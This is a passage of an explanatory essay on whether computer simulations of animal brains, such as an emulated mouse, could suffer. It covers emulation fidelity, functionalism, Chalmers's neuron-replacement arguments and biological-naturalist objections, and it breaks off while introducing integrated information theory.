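# Suffering in simulated animal brains and the case for welfare review

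## What is a simulated animal brain, and why would anyone worry about its welfare?

A simulated animal brain is a computer program that reproduces some of the activity of an animal's nervous system. Neuroscientists have written such programs for the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly, the larval zebrafish and parts of the mouse brain, mostly to learn how nervous systems work. Some researchers also hope that a good enough program could one day replace laboratory animals in experiments. A few philosophers and scientists have asked whether those experiments would hurt the program as they hurt the animal.

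A nervous system consists largely of neurons, cells that pass electrical signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through branches called dendrites. When enough signals arrive close together, it sends a brief pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre. The fibre has synapses along it and at its end, junctions where one neuron excites or inhibits the next, usually by releasing a chemical. A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a mouse has roughly 70 million.

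### From animal to program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides copying a brain into three parts. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in the living animal, for instance with molecules that glow when a cell is active. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images to map the brain's wiring, and people correct its mistakes. Finally, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them according to the map, and adjust the unknown values until the program's activity resembles the recordings.

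Maps made with an electron microscope show where synapses are but little about which chemicals they use or how strongly they act, so modellers have to infer much of this. Complete maps exist only for small animals, such as the worm and the adult fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons.

Two programs can behave alike for different reasons, and the reasons matter more for welfare than the behaviour does. A video-game rat that plays a recorded squeal whenever the player treads on its tail acts a little like a rat, but nothing inside it corresponds to a rat's brain. The usual vocabulary for this difference comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that followed a 2007 workshop. It reserves the word "emulation" for a model that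 copies the internal causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

They also put the distinction in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, including every voltage and synaptic strength. A rule f takes the present state and the incoming signals I to the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into outputs such as commands to muscles, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X and rules F and G. If it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, within some tolerance, it simulates the brain. To be an emulation, it must also satisfy F = f once we pair each state of the model with a state of the brain. The video-game rat might pass the first test over a very narrow range of inputs, but it would fail the second.

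Taken literally, the definition is too strict. Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting state grow until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave this way. They suggest a looser standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the random noise that a living brain tolerates.

Most neuroscientists use "simulation" for any computer model that reproduces some of a nervous system's activity. An emulation is a simulation faithful enough to have essentially the same internal causal structure as the brain it copies. This standard is hard to meet. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten dimensions, none did well on all of them, and some of the features they looked for appeared in no model.

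### How fine must the copy be?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which one could copy a brain. Near the coarse end, a model represents only how active each population of neurons is on average and how strongly it drives other populations. At the next finer level, each neuron is a separate unit that adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The simplest such unit, the integrate-and-fire neuron, has no shape, so a signal that lands on the tip of a dendrite can count the same as one that lands beside the cell body.

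Compartment models also represent the neuron's shape. They divide its branches into short segments and treat each segment's membrane as an electrical circuit, in which ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through) act as variable resistors. The computer then calculates the voltage in every segment. Finer levels of detail cover molecules, starting with the concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites, then proteins, and finally single molecules and their quantum interactions.

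More detailed simulations take far more computation. In one estimate that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, an integrate-and-fire neuron takes about 5 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of ion channels, take about 1,200 for a single compartment, and a neuron with all its branches may need thousands of compartments.

An emulation doesn't need to model the finest level of detail if a coarser one will do. To run an old computer game on a new machine, a programmer can copy the logic of the old processor and ignore the currents in its transistors, because the logic does not depend on their details. Physicists call this scale separation. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies alter large ones, so a model that leaves out the small eddies becomes inaccurate. Brain emulation is possible at some manageable level of detail if brains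 resemble processors in this respect, but it may never be possible if they resemble turbulent water.

Views on the level of detail an emulation needs rest mostly on informed opinion. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus fell between spiking neurons and metabolites. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought an emulation might need the states and positions of protein complexes, at least at first. The poll is weak evidence because the group was so small, but better evidence has been slow to arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider which biological details a faithful emulation needs to be a central unresolved question, and they name glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), particular proteins and neuromodulators as candidates.

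Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. In mammals, they include the body's own opioids, which dull pain. Zanichelli and colleagues write that current models still largely omit neuromodulation. So a program could reproduce a mouse's flinch while lacking much of the chemistry that governs how much the injury bothers the mouse.

The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, came to think that its report had skipped the hardest part. In *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he denied that the report was a roadmap at all. He said it dealt almost entirely with scanning the structure of brains and did not explicitly address how to work out the rules by which an unknown system turns inputs into outputs. In the symbols above, a scan provides a lot of information about x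 but less about f.

A brain also needs something to sense and something to move. Walking depends on a loop in which motor neurons make muscles contract, the muscles move a leg, stretch receptors signal its new position, and the neurons adjust. Modellers had built such loops for stick insects and for the hind legs of a cat well before 2008. An embodied simulation links a simulated nervous system to a simulated body that senses and moves, usually in a simulated environment. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" body, which gives the brain enough of the right information to function, from a convincing one, which would feel nearly or exactly like the original.

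Much of what hurts an animal reaches its brain through the body. A simulated rat may have no tail to pinch, but an experimenter could still feed its brain the signals that a pinched tail would send.

### Damage, feeling and moral standing

In everyday speech, "pain" refers to several things that are separable in animals and would be separable in programs. One is nociception, the nervous system's detection of damaging stimuli. It can occur without felt pain. A frog with its brain removed will still wipe acid from its skin, because circuits in the spinal cord handle the reflex.

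Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A dog lying by a fire is sentient if the warmth feels pleasant to it. A thermostat also responds to warmth, but nobody thinks the warmth feels pleasant to the thermostat. Suffering is experience that is unpleasant for its subject and that is, other things equal, wrong to cause. It can occur without injury, as when a rat in a cage feels terror because a cat is next to it.

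A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Immanuel Kant thought animals were not moral patients, and that a man who beats his dog does wrong because cruelty to dogs hardens him towards people. Jeremy Bentham thought the test was whether a creature can suffer, which would make the dog a moral patient.

These definitions leave open what sort of thing can have experiences. One answer draws on functionalism, the view that a state counts as pain, hunger or any other mental state because of its causal role. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and in turn makes an animal cry out, guard the wound and avoid the place where it was hurt. An octopus's nervous system is organized very differently from a rat's, but on this view an octopus is in pain if it has a state that plays that role.

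Functionalism also applies to things that are not alive. Suppose engineers replaced every neuron in a rat with an electronic part that responded to each incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. Philosophers would call the result a functional isomorph of the original rat, meaning a system with the same fine-grained causal organisation but made of different materials. A functionalist would expect it to feel whatever the original rat felt. Philosophers disagree about whether a program on an ordinary computer could also be a functional isomorph of a rat's brain.

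Sandberg and Bostrom stayed out of that dispute. Their criteria for success range from a list of the brain's parts to the emulation of one individual brain. For an animal, meeting the last of these would mean that someone who knew the animal could recognise it in the copy. They treated "mind emulation", in which the copy has subjective experience of the same kind as the original's, as a separate criterion and declined to examine it. An emulated mouse could therefore meet every standard they did examine without making it any clearer whether it can suffer.

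### How the worry arose

Anders Sandberg, first author of the 2008 report, had worked as a computational neuroscientist and run simulated neural networks. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls switching off his computer one evening, realising that he was also deleting a network, and wondering whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria he was no doubt squashing as he walked across the floor, but he thought a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

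A small model can still be complex. *CyberChild* (Cotterill, 2003) describes a simulated infant whose design followed the known circuitry of the mammalian nervous system, with each group of neurons reduced to simple on-off units. It could hear and feel touch, and it had muscles for crying, feeding and bladder control. It also had what Cotterill called pain receptors, which responded to a full bladder, an unchanged nappy, or too little milk in the stomach combined with low blood sugar. Cotterill built the model to search for the neural basis of consciousness. He had seen no hint of consciousness in it, but he knew of no fundamental reason why it could not eventually develop there, and he hoped to detect it by watching whether the infant acquired new reflexes.

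CyberChild troubled Sandberg, even though each of its brain regions had only 21 units. By contrast, a simulation that Eugene Izhikevich ran in 2005 had a hundred billion neurons, about as many as a human brain, and took 50 days to compute one second of activity. Izhikevich saved memory by generating the connections whenever the program needed them, so the wiring didn't reproduce any particular brain's. CyberChild was far smaller, but it had hunger, a cry and an arrangement of parts copied from an infant's. None of this makes it likely that CyberChild felt anything, and its crude units fall far short of any emulation. It is still uncomfortable that someone set out to make a conscious infant and gave it pain receptors.

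The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objected to the whole enterprise in the same year. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes him comparing the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had deliberately engineered to have mental disabilities. He argued that early machines would have all sorts of defects and would experience them, and that no ethics committee would have a member to represent the machines.

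The technical literature has mostly not addressed these questions. The 2007 workshop avoided ethics on the ground that people could discuss it better once they understood the brain better, and Zanichelli and colleagues also set it aside eighteen years later. Sandberg's own later work filled most of the gap. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveyed the field's moral problems, gave substantial attention to animals, and proposed that people judge the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, credits him with pioneering ethical reflection on the subject. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg says that the feasibility of emulation depends on several philosophical theses, including functionalism, and on empirical facts such as scale separation. He did not claim to have shown that emulation would work.

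Sandberg's best-known illustration compares a real rat with a simulated one. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he imagines pinching the tail of a rat in his laboratory. The rat squeals and runs off in pain, and such treatment of research animals is strictly regulated. He then imagines putting on virtual-reality gloves and pinching the tail of a simulated rat. "Is this as bad as doing this to a real rat?" he asks.

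One might object to the second pinch for two reasons. The first, which is Kant's kind of objection, concerns the person doing the pinching. According to a line from the 2014 paper, quoted by Live Science, the same cruel impulse is present whether the mouse is biological or emulated. That may well be true, but this objection would apply nearly as well to someone who tormented the video-game rat for fun. The second is that the pinch hurts the rat. This objection holds only if the simulated rat can be hurt, and it would apply equally to a kind and careful scientist with an excellent reason for the experiment.

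IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which summarises a talk by Sandberg, presents a perfect computer copy of an animal as the ideal laboratory animal and the logical endpoint of efforts to replace animal experiments with simulations. The more closely an emulated mouse matches a living one, the more its responses to a painful procedure reveal about the living mouse, and the stronger the reason to suspect that the procedure is painful for the emulation too. Researchers could also run many copies of an emulation and restart them from a backup, so one experiment could involve far more subjects than any animal house could hold.

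Sandberg told Ars Technica that he was not worried about any simulation then in existence, though he expected that to change within a few years. Whether such worry is justified depends on whether a simulated brain could suffer, which in turn depends on whether functionalism is true and which animals can suffer. The urgency depends on how soon anyone could build a simulation faithful enough that it might suffer. If someone did, laboratories would need to know what rules to apply to a subject they can pause, copy and erase, because existing rules assume a living animal.

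## If functionalism is true, would a faithful simulation of an animal brain suffer?

Functionalism is a view about what mental states are, and it takes a few more steps to get from there to a conclusion about simulations. Suppose a mouse suffers because of an injured nerve, and someone runs an emulation of its brain in the same condition. The argument that the emulation suffers goes like this:

1. The mouse suffers.
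2. Its suffering consists in a functional state, meaning a state defined by its causes and effects.
3. The emulation is in the same functional state.
4. Therefore, the emulation suffers.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise. The premise that the mouse suffers depends on evidence about mice. Someone who thinks mice feel nothing has no reason to worry about a faithful copy of one.

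The premise that suffering consists in a functional state is functionalism applied to unpleasant experience. The emulation would also suffer on the weaker premise that the laws of nature guarantee that suffering accompanies the functional state, even if suffering is something more than that state.

A functionalist can hold that causal roles matter without knowing which ones matter for suffering. The definition of an emulation therefore doesn't establish that it is in the same state as the animal's brain, though it can seem to. A program might copy every neuron and still omit something outside the neurons that matters for suffering. It might also reproduce the causal roles that matter while falling well short of an emulation.

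If the emulation suffers, it is hard to see why its suffering should count for less than the mouse's. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if a relevant difference between them justifies it. Their main argument concerns machines that resemble humans, but they note that one could make a weaker version about mammals. They think only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so a brain's material matters only through its effects on those properties. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose a similar principle for beings that have the same functions and the same conscious experience. To apply either principle here, we would first need to know that the emulation's experience is the same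 as the mouse's, and that requires some reason to think that the material makes no difference to experience.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known reasons in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He argues that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, provided that they match at a fine enough level of detail and are in corresponding states. He uses "functional organisation" to mean the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, whatever they are made of. Specifying it requires a list of the parts, the states each can be in, and rules like those Sandberg and Bostrom wrote as f and g.

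Chalmers's fading qualia argument starts by assuming the opposite. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache.) Chalmers describes a man at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, and supposes that a silicon system with the same organisation as the man's brain, called Robot, would feel nothing. Surgeons replace the man's neurons one by one with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until he has become a copy of Robot. His organisation never changes, so at every stage he behaves as he would have without the surgery, admiring the players' bright uniforms and complaining about his head.

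If Robot feels nothing, the man's experience must disappear at some point during the procedure. It could vanish all at once, so that a single neuron makes the difference between a full-blown headache and nothing. Chalmers finds this very implausible. No known fundamental law contains such a jump, and the surgeons could repeat the procedure inside the crucial neuron until the headache depended on a few molecules.

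Otherwise, the experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is partway through the operation. Joe sees faded pink where he once saw bright red, and feels only a twinge where his head once throbbed. He still insists that the uniforms are bright and his headache is terrible, and he believes it, if beliefs depend on functional organisation. He is conscious and reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he feels. Chalmers thinks it far more likely that the experience doesn't fade and that Robot is conscious.

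Chalmers quotes the philosopher John Searle, who had described a different outcome. As the chips go in, the patient realises with horror that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this new thought, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and the chips are doing what the replaced neurons did.

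Even if Robot is conscious, it might feel something different from what the man feels. The dancing qualia argument is meant to rule this out. Suppose the man sees red where his silicon counterpart sees blue. If surgeons replaced his brain with silicon in ten equal steps, at least one step would have to change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeons would then build a silicon version of the tenth of the brain replaced in that step and install it in his head beside the original, with a switch between the two.

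Each time someone flips the switch, the man's experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to blue or back again. Because his functional organisation is the same on either setting, he notices nothing and carries on as before, even though he is staring straight at the apple. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's predicament. One could make the same argument with a switch that changed the man's experience from agony to pleasant warmth.

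The argument cannot rule out differences in experience too slight to notice. It also does not directly cover copies that run at a different speed from the brain, as many emulations would, because a circuit running at the wrong speed could not be swapped in. Chalmers replies that one could first adjust the copy's speed to match the brain's, and that it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what a system feels.

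Without claiming a proof, Chalmers argues that his opponents have to accept something very implausible, namely that a rational person paying full attention could be badly wrong about his own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find this so implausible. If the signal that reaches the front of the brain is the same on both settings of the switch, he sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change in experience.

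Mogensen (2025) notes in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Ned Block has a related complaint about Joe. Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, which sounds like a malfunction. Chalmers denies that it is one because Joe's organisation is normal, but that assumes only changes in organisation can count as malfunctions.

In his own reply, Mogensen grants that rational people know what they are feeling. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the activity still counts as brain activity, just as it would become unclear whether a bronze statue was still a bronze if its metal were gradually replaced with gold. Partway through the replacement of Joe's neurons, there is no definite fact about whether he still has his old headache, and he definitely has no other experience. It is therefore not definitely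 true that Joe is conscious, so he is not a conscious man who mistakes a twinge for agony.

The reply depends on the further assumption that the parts of a conscious brain are conscious only as parts of the whole pattern. Without it, surgeons could start with the neurons that handle vision, and Joe would go blind without noticing. Mogensen considers the assumption plausible but controversial, and notes that Chalmers accepts something like it.

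These replies let someone who already thinks experience requires living tissue keep that view without accepting anything as strange as Joe. They don't show that silicon cannot feel, and they are less of a problem for a functionalist because they give no reason to think the tissue matters. But they do mean that the replacement arguments shouldn't make anyone nearly certain that silicon can feel.

### A test that stops at humans

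The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley turned the dancing qualia argument into a test for digital systems. They call two systems functionally connected if a series of small changes, each preserving fine-grained organisation, would lead from one to the other. Nobody has to carry out the changes, but the laws of nature must allow every system in the series, and no step may replace more than a tenth of the system. A digital system passes the test if it is functionally connected to some possible "normally-functioning" human, meaning a conscious, rational adult without cognitive impairments, psychiatric disorders, drugs or implants that would interfere.

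If the system passes and is conscious, Saad and Bradley conclude that its experiences are probably similar to that human's. Otherwise, someone could build a switch like Chalmers's, and a person whose faculties were intact would fail to notice huge changes in what he felt. They allow that the experiences might differ slightly, because a switch between two similar pains might go unnoticed. They still expect a system that passes to suffer when it enters the functional states that go with human suffering, so their wider scheme involves monitoring such systems and keeping them out of those states.

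The test requires only part of what functionalism claims. A functionalist would say that a copy of a person made of antimatter, with the same organisation as the original, would feel what the original feels. Saad and Bradley leave that open, because their argument covers only systems that could be turned into one another by gradual replacement. No surgeon could swap a person's parts for antimatter ones one at a time, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact. Saad and Bradley prefer not to base a decision about suffering on a theory as disputed as functionalism.

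A mouse emulation fails the test because human and mouse brains are organised differently, so no series of changes that preserves organisation leads from one to the other. Failing the test does not show that the emulation cannot suffer. The series could start from a living mouse instead of a human, but that would make the argument behind the test much weaker.

Joe's case is hard to accept because he has false beliefs about his experience. Chalmers restricts his claim about self-knowledge to conscious beings with "the appropriate conceptual sophistication", which a mouse probably lacks. Suppose surgeons replaced the injured mouse's neurons one by one and its pain faded as they went. Halfway through, the mouse would still limp and guard its paw, although it now felt only a twinge. That would be odd, but the mouse would not be mistaken, because it never had any beliefs about how much its paw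 hurt.

A switch in the mouse's head raises the same problem. The mouse would keep its weight off the paw even after the pain stopped, because its organisation is the same on either setting, so what it felt would not match what it did. But people have first-hand experience of noticing changes in their own pain, and not of how a mouse's pain is tied to its behaviour. The mismatch is therefore weaker evidence that the scenario is impossible than it is in the human case.

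Part of Chalmers's case applies equally to mice. It would be just as strange for a mouse's pain to vanish when a single neuron is replaced with silicon as it would be for a person's. But someone who doubts that silicon can support experience can instead say that the pain fades gradually, which is fairly easy to accept in a mouse.

Saad and Bradley discuss several ways to widen their test, such as including people who do not function normally, or who have taken drugs or had implants. They exclude people whose experiences are inaccessible to others, because the test only lets us apply to a simulation what we already know about the original. A mouse presents a similar difficulty. In a footnote, they mention adding animals to the test but leave this for future research.

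Saad and Bradley also consider matching systems at a coarser level of detail. One could then ask whether a mouse and a human process pain in the same way at some level that ignores their other differences. But at a coarse enough level a human is functionally connected to a laptop, so one would have to show that the dancing qualia argument still works at the chosen level. They leave open how coarse the matching can be.

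Another proposal is to apply the test repeatedly. Engineers start from a digital system that passes, make a modest change, such as adding one per cent to its memory, and treat the result as a new starting point. Saad and Bradley have improvements in mind, but in principle the changes could instead reduce a human mind towards a mouse's. At some point the system would lose the ability to report or think about its experience, and from then on the argument would have the same gap as it has for the mouse. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that each repetition somewhat weakens our access to what the system feels.

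The most promising extension relies on neuroscience. If researchers learned which functional states go with which human experiences, they could look for the same states in systems that can't be reached from a human brain by a series of replacements. A reliable functional marker of unpleasantness in people might be evidence about whether an emulated mouse has unpleasant experiences. Saad and Bradley say that scientists do not yet have a systematic catalogue of such markers. A marker found in humans also might not mean the same thing in a mouse.

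### Reaching the mouse by way of the human

We can extend the replacement arguments from humans to animals without needing a mouse to notice anything. If the arguments convince us that a person with a silicon brain would feel what he felt before, then experience in humans depends on how the brain is organised, and the material of its parts matters only insofar as it affects that organisation. Mouse neurons are made of much the same stuff as human neurons and work in much the same way, so it would be strange if experience depended on the material itself in mice but not in people.

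Chalmers makes a similar argument about brains for which gradual replacement happens to be impossible. Accepting his principle only where replacement is possible seems arbitrary to him. Saad and Bradley's antimatter case is a reason not to rely on this argument too heavily, but it does not apply to mice. If a chip can replace a human neuron, there is no obvious reason a similar chip could not replace a mouse neuron.

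The indirect route is the better argument for mice, but the human case relies on what people can notice, so it doesn't cover experiences they can't notice. On some theories of consciousness that Mogensen discusses, activity in the visual areas at the back of the brain can be conscious even when it isn't available for report. If so, people have some experiences they can't introspect, and the replacement arguments don't show whether those experiences would survive in silicon. All of a mouse's experience might be of this kind.

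Chalmers considers a version of this problem when he asks whether colours at the unattended edge of a person's vision could change without his noticing. He concedes that the argument doesn't rule this out, but he finds it unattractive to suppose that experience depends on organisation when we attend to it and on something else when we don't. That seems right, but it is an appeal to simplicity. It supports the conclusion about mice, though that conclusion remains less secure than the one about people. If Mogensen's reply succeeds in the human case, there is no conclusion about people to extend to mice.

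A committed functionalist should accept that a mouse emulation would suffer if the original mouse does. Someone who leans towards functionalism only because of Joe and the switch should be somewhat less confident that an emulated mouse would suffer than that an emulated person would.

### Which functions matter?

Even if functionalism is true, we still have to decide what a simulation must copy. Chalmers considers a description of the brain detailed enough if it determines everything the animal is disposed to do. He thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably sufficient, and that a coarser one might be. This standard suits his argument, which requires Joe to go on talking as before. But it may require more detail than suffering does, since much of what determines a mouse's behaviour, such as the control of its whiskers, may have little to do with why its injured paw bothers it.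 A program could lack many of the mouse's functions and still have the ones that make pain unpleasant.

In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik wonders whether a simulation of his brain would fail to count because it left out atomic-level quantum mechanics, and whether a tiny model of his brain's general behaviour would count even if it had no neurons. He doesn't think there is a hidden fact that would settle such questions, because he thinks people partly have to choose what they mean by suffering. Chalmers expects a lawful relation between organisation and experience, so for him there is a right answer, even if it is very hard to find.

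Functionalists don't treat neurons as special. Chalmers says that if glial cells play a significant role, then they are part of the functional organisation and the surgeons would have to replace them too. The same reasoning applies to a stress hormone in the blood or an opioid released in the spinal cord. A simulation need not contain the molecule if something else in the program plays the same role. For example, a rule that made certain neurons harder to excite for a few minutes could replace an opioid if the same conditions switched it on and off and it had the same effects.

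It is harder to say whether the simulation would need a body. Tomasik imagines someone gradually replacing all the signals from his eyes, skin and internal organs with fake ones that carry the same information. He would not be able to tell. This suggests that an emulated mouse needs the right bodily signals but doesn't need a living body to send them. Phantom pain also suggests this, since people can feel pain in an amputated foot. But a functionalist could also define pain partly by its connection to real injury and escape. Under that definition, it would be doubtful whether a brain emulation that only received the signals of a pinched tail was in pain, and an embodied simulation with a virtual tail would be a better candidate.

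Matching outputs is more clearly not enough, as the video-game rat shows. Bostrom and Shulman describe a more sophisticated case, a virtual animal controlled by a program that learns from rewards and penalties. Its damage sensors trigger penalties, so it learns to avoid setting off the sensors, cradles a limb if that helps, and searches for virtual opioids that dampen them. Bostrom and Shulman say it would meet the behavioural criteria scientists use to identify pain in animals, but accept that it might lack key internal features. A simulation that modellers had tuned only to move like a mouse might lack them too.

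Another question is whether a program on an ordinary computer has the brain's causal structure or only describes it. The program stores each neuron as a set of numbers in memory, and a processor updates the numbers in turn. Chalmers addresses this question by imagining tiny people who each do the job of one neuron. They gradually take over each other's work and keep written records of every neuron's state, until one clerk is doing everything. If the causal pattern survives among the marks on paper, Chalmers thinks the same arguments suggest that the whole system has experiences, although the clerk does not share them.

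The natural view for a functionalist seems to be that it would. Changing the number for one simulated neuron changes the numbers for its neighbours at the next step, so the neurons in the program do depend on one another. Tomasik leans the same way but is not entirely sure that software should count equally with hardware. He has particular trouble with a program that only tracks the position of every particle in a body, though he observes that real brains also consist of particles that have no concept of minds. Some theories of consciousness hold that ordinary computers lack the right physical structure, however good the program is, but those theories reject functionalism.

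### One injured mouse copied at three levels of detail

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a mouse has an injured nerve in its hind leg. It holds the paw off the floor, pulls away from a light touch, and sleeps badly. It also prefers a chamber where it once received a painkiller to an identical one where it didn't.

The coarsest copy represents only the average activity of each large population of neurons. When activity rises in the population that handles signals from the leg, it also rises in populations that produce guarding, and a simulated mouse on the screen limps. A functionalist who defined pain very loosely, as whatever is caused by injury and causes guarding, might have to say that this copy is in pain. Most would take this as a sign that the definition is too loose. The model has a few dozen quantities where the mouse has millions of interacting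 cells, and nothing in it corresponds to the mouse learning which chamber brings relief. A functionalist should think it unlikely that this copy suffers because so much of pain's functional role is missing, not because the on-screen mouse is crudely drawn.

A finer copy models every neuron as a simple unit, connected according to the mouse's own connectome and linked to a simulated body. It leaves out hormones, glial cells and neuromodulators. Suppose it limps, pulls away from a light touch and produces realistic patterns of spikes. But it has no opioid system, so a simulated painkiller has nothing to act on, and the copy cannot learn to prefer the chamber where it received one. This copy reproduces much of the functional role of pain but lacks some of the parts that control how much an injury bothers the mouse.

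Functionalism alone doesn't settle whether a simulation that lacks some of the brain's chemistry would suffer. If the missing chemistry only adjusts the strength of a state that the neurons produce, the copy may well suffer, but if it helps make that state unpleasant, the copy may detect damage without finding it unpleasant. A functionalist should treat the copy as a serious candidate for suffering and ask what changes in a living mouse when researchers block the same chemicals.

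The most detailed copy, an emulation, represents the branches of each neuron, the glial cells, the neuromodulators, the hormones and the signals from the body, with errors smaller than the random noise in a living brain. It limps, sleeps badly and seeks out the chamber with the painkiller because of the same internal processes as the mouse. A functionalist who believes that the mouse suffers should be almost as confident that this copy does. She would have to name a function that the mouse has and the copy lacks to deny it.

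### Partial and faulty copies

Modellers will probably build many faulty copies before they build a faithful one, if they ever do. Functionalism gives no reason to think that a copy with half of the mouse's functions would suffer half as much, because removing part of a mechanism can have almost any effect on what the mechanism does.

A partial copy might suffer less, but this could mean either that its pain is milder or that there is less of it. Bostrom and Shulman distinguish the two. They propose that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, although the experience is no more intense. They also suggest that the amount of experience may depend on how unambiguously a system carries out the relevant computation. On that view, a partial copy might have pain as intense as the mouse's, but less of it.

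Size alone is a poor guide to how much a simulated brain would suffer. Tomasik thinks the number of neurons should not matter if a large brain uses many to send a signal that a small brain sends with one. So a modeller who merged neurons that do the same job in the mouse's brain might make the program smaller without reducing its pain.

Leaving out a crucial part could also abolish suffering. People with pain asymbolia feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. Saad and Bradley suggest that engineers might one day deliberately give digital minds an artificial version of this condition. A modeller could do the same by accident. Other omissions might remove experience entirely. Sandberg has said in an interview that a simulated brain showing something like an epileptic seizure would probably not be conscious, although he would take the seizure as a sign that the simulation was getting closer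 to something worrying. Some simulations may also be borderline cases of consciousness. Mogensen thinks it would be incredible if a sharp line separated conscious from unconscious life in the course of evolution. If he is right, there need not be a sharp line in a series of increasingly detailed simulations either.

A faulty copy might also suffer more than the animal. A simulation with accurate pain circuits but no counterpart to the brain's own opioids might respond to a minor injury as a mouse would to a severe one, and keep responding after a mouse would have recovered. Saad and Bradley mention a related danger. Someone trying to make suffering less likely might remove a feature they think consciousness requires, and end up with a system that may still be conscious and whose goals are constantly frustrated.

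It would be hard to tell whether a faulty copy of a mouse's brain was suffering. With a faithful copy, one can ask what the mouse would feel in the same situation. A faulty copy has no living counterpart, so the replacement arguments do not apply to it, and its behaviour could be misleading. A copy with a bug in its movement circuits might be in severe pain but unable to flinch, while another might thrash about and feel nothing.

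The order in which modellers add detail could therefore affect how much suffering they cause. Suppose a team gets the pain pathways working first and adds the opioid system years later. If the pathways alone are enough for suffering, the unfinished version could suffer more than both the crude model before it and the faithful one after it.

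## What if suffering depends on living tissue rather than function?

Most people who doubt that an emulated mouse could suffer accept that a living mouse can, but reject a later step in the functionalist's argument. Some deny that suffering is a functional state. Others think suffering depends on organisation but deny that an ordinary computer can have the right kind, however good its program. This second group might still worry about a simulated mouse that ran on a different kind of machine.

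### Storms and calculators

In 1980 Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulated brain would understand or feel anything. In his view, a program only manipulates symbols, which stand for rain or neurons because people interpret them that way.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives the example of digestion. A model of a stomach doesn't break down any food, because digestion partly consists in what happens to a particular material. Likewise, when something frightens a simulated mouse, a number representing the concentration of a stress hormone goes up, but no hormone enters a bloodstream.

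The usual reply is that simulating some processes actually carries them out. In a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant asks whether a simulated calculator adds and multiplies numbers. It does, and its answers are as good as the original's. Similarly, someone who runs an old Atari console in software can play its games.

Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects, which makes simulating pain more like simulating a calculation than simulating rain. Seth accepts that a simulated calculation is a real one, but he thinks a simulation is guaranteed to produce experience only if computation is enough for experience, which is the claim in dispute. Some people argue that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person. Seth replies that it would only if the simulated person could feel anything.

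A meteorologist could model every droplet in a storm and the computer would stay dry. As an argument against simulated suffering, this comparison persuades only someone who already thinks that feeling, like wetness, can't be produced by a simulation. It does show that even a perfect model of a mouse's brain wouldn't by itself establish that anything feels pain.

Someone could also accept that a simulated mouse learns but deny that it ever feels pain. A simulated mouse that works out the route through a simulated maze has solved a real problem, and Seth grants that intelligence is largely a matter of what a system can do.

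Searle would have denied that a simulated animal could feel merely by running the right program. He allowed that an artificial machine could feel if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he never worked out which powers those were, and later sceptics disagree about them.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the structure of cause and effect inside a physical system. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), depends on how much the state of the whole system constrains its earlier and later states, beyond what its parts would do separately.

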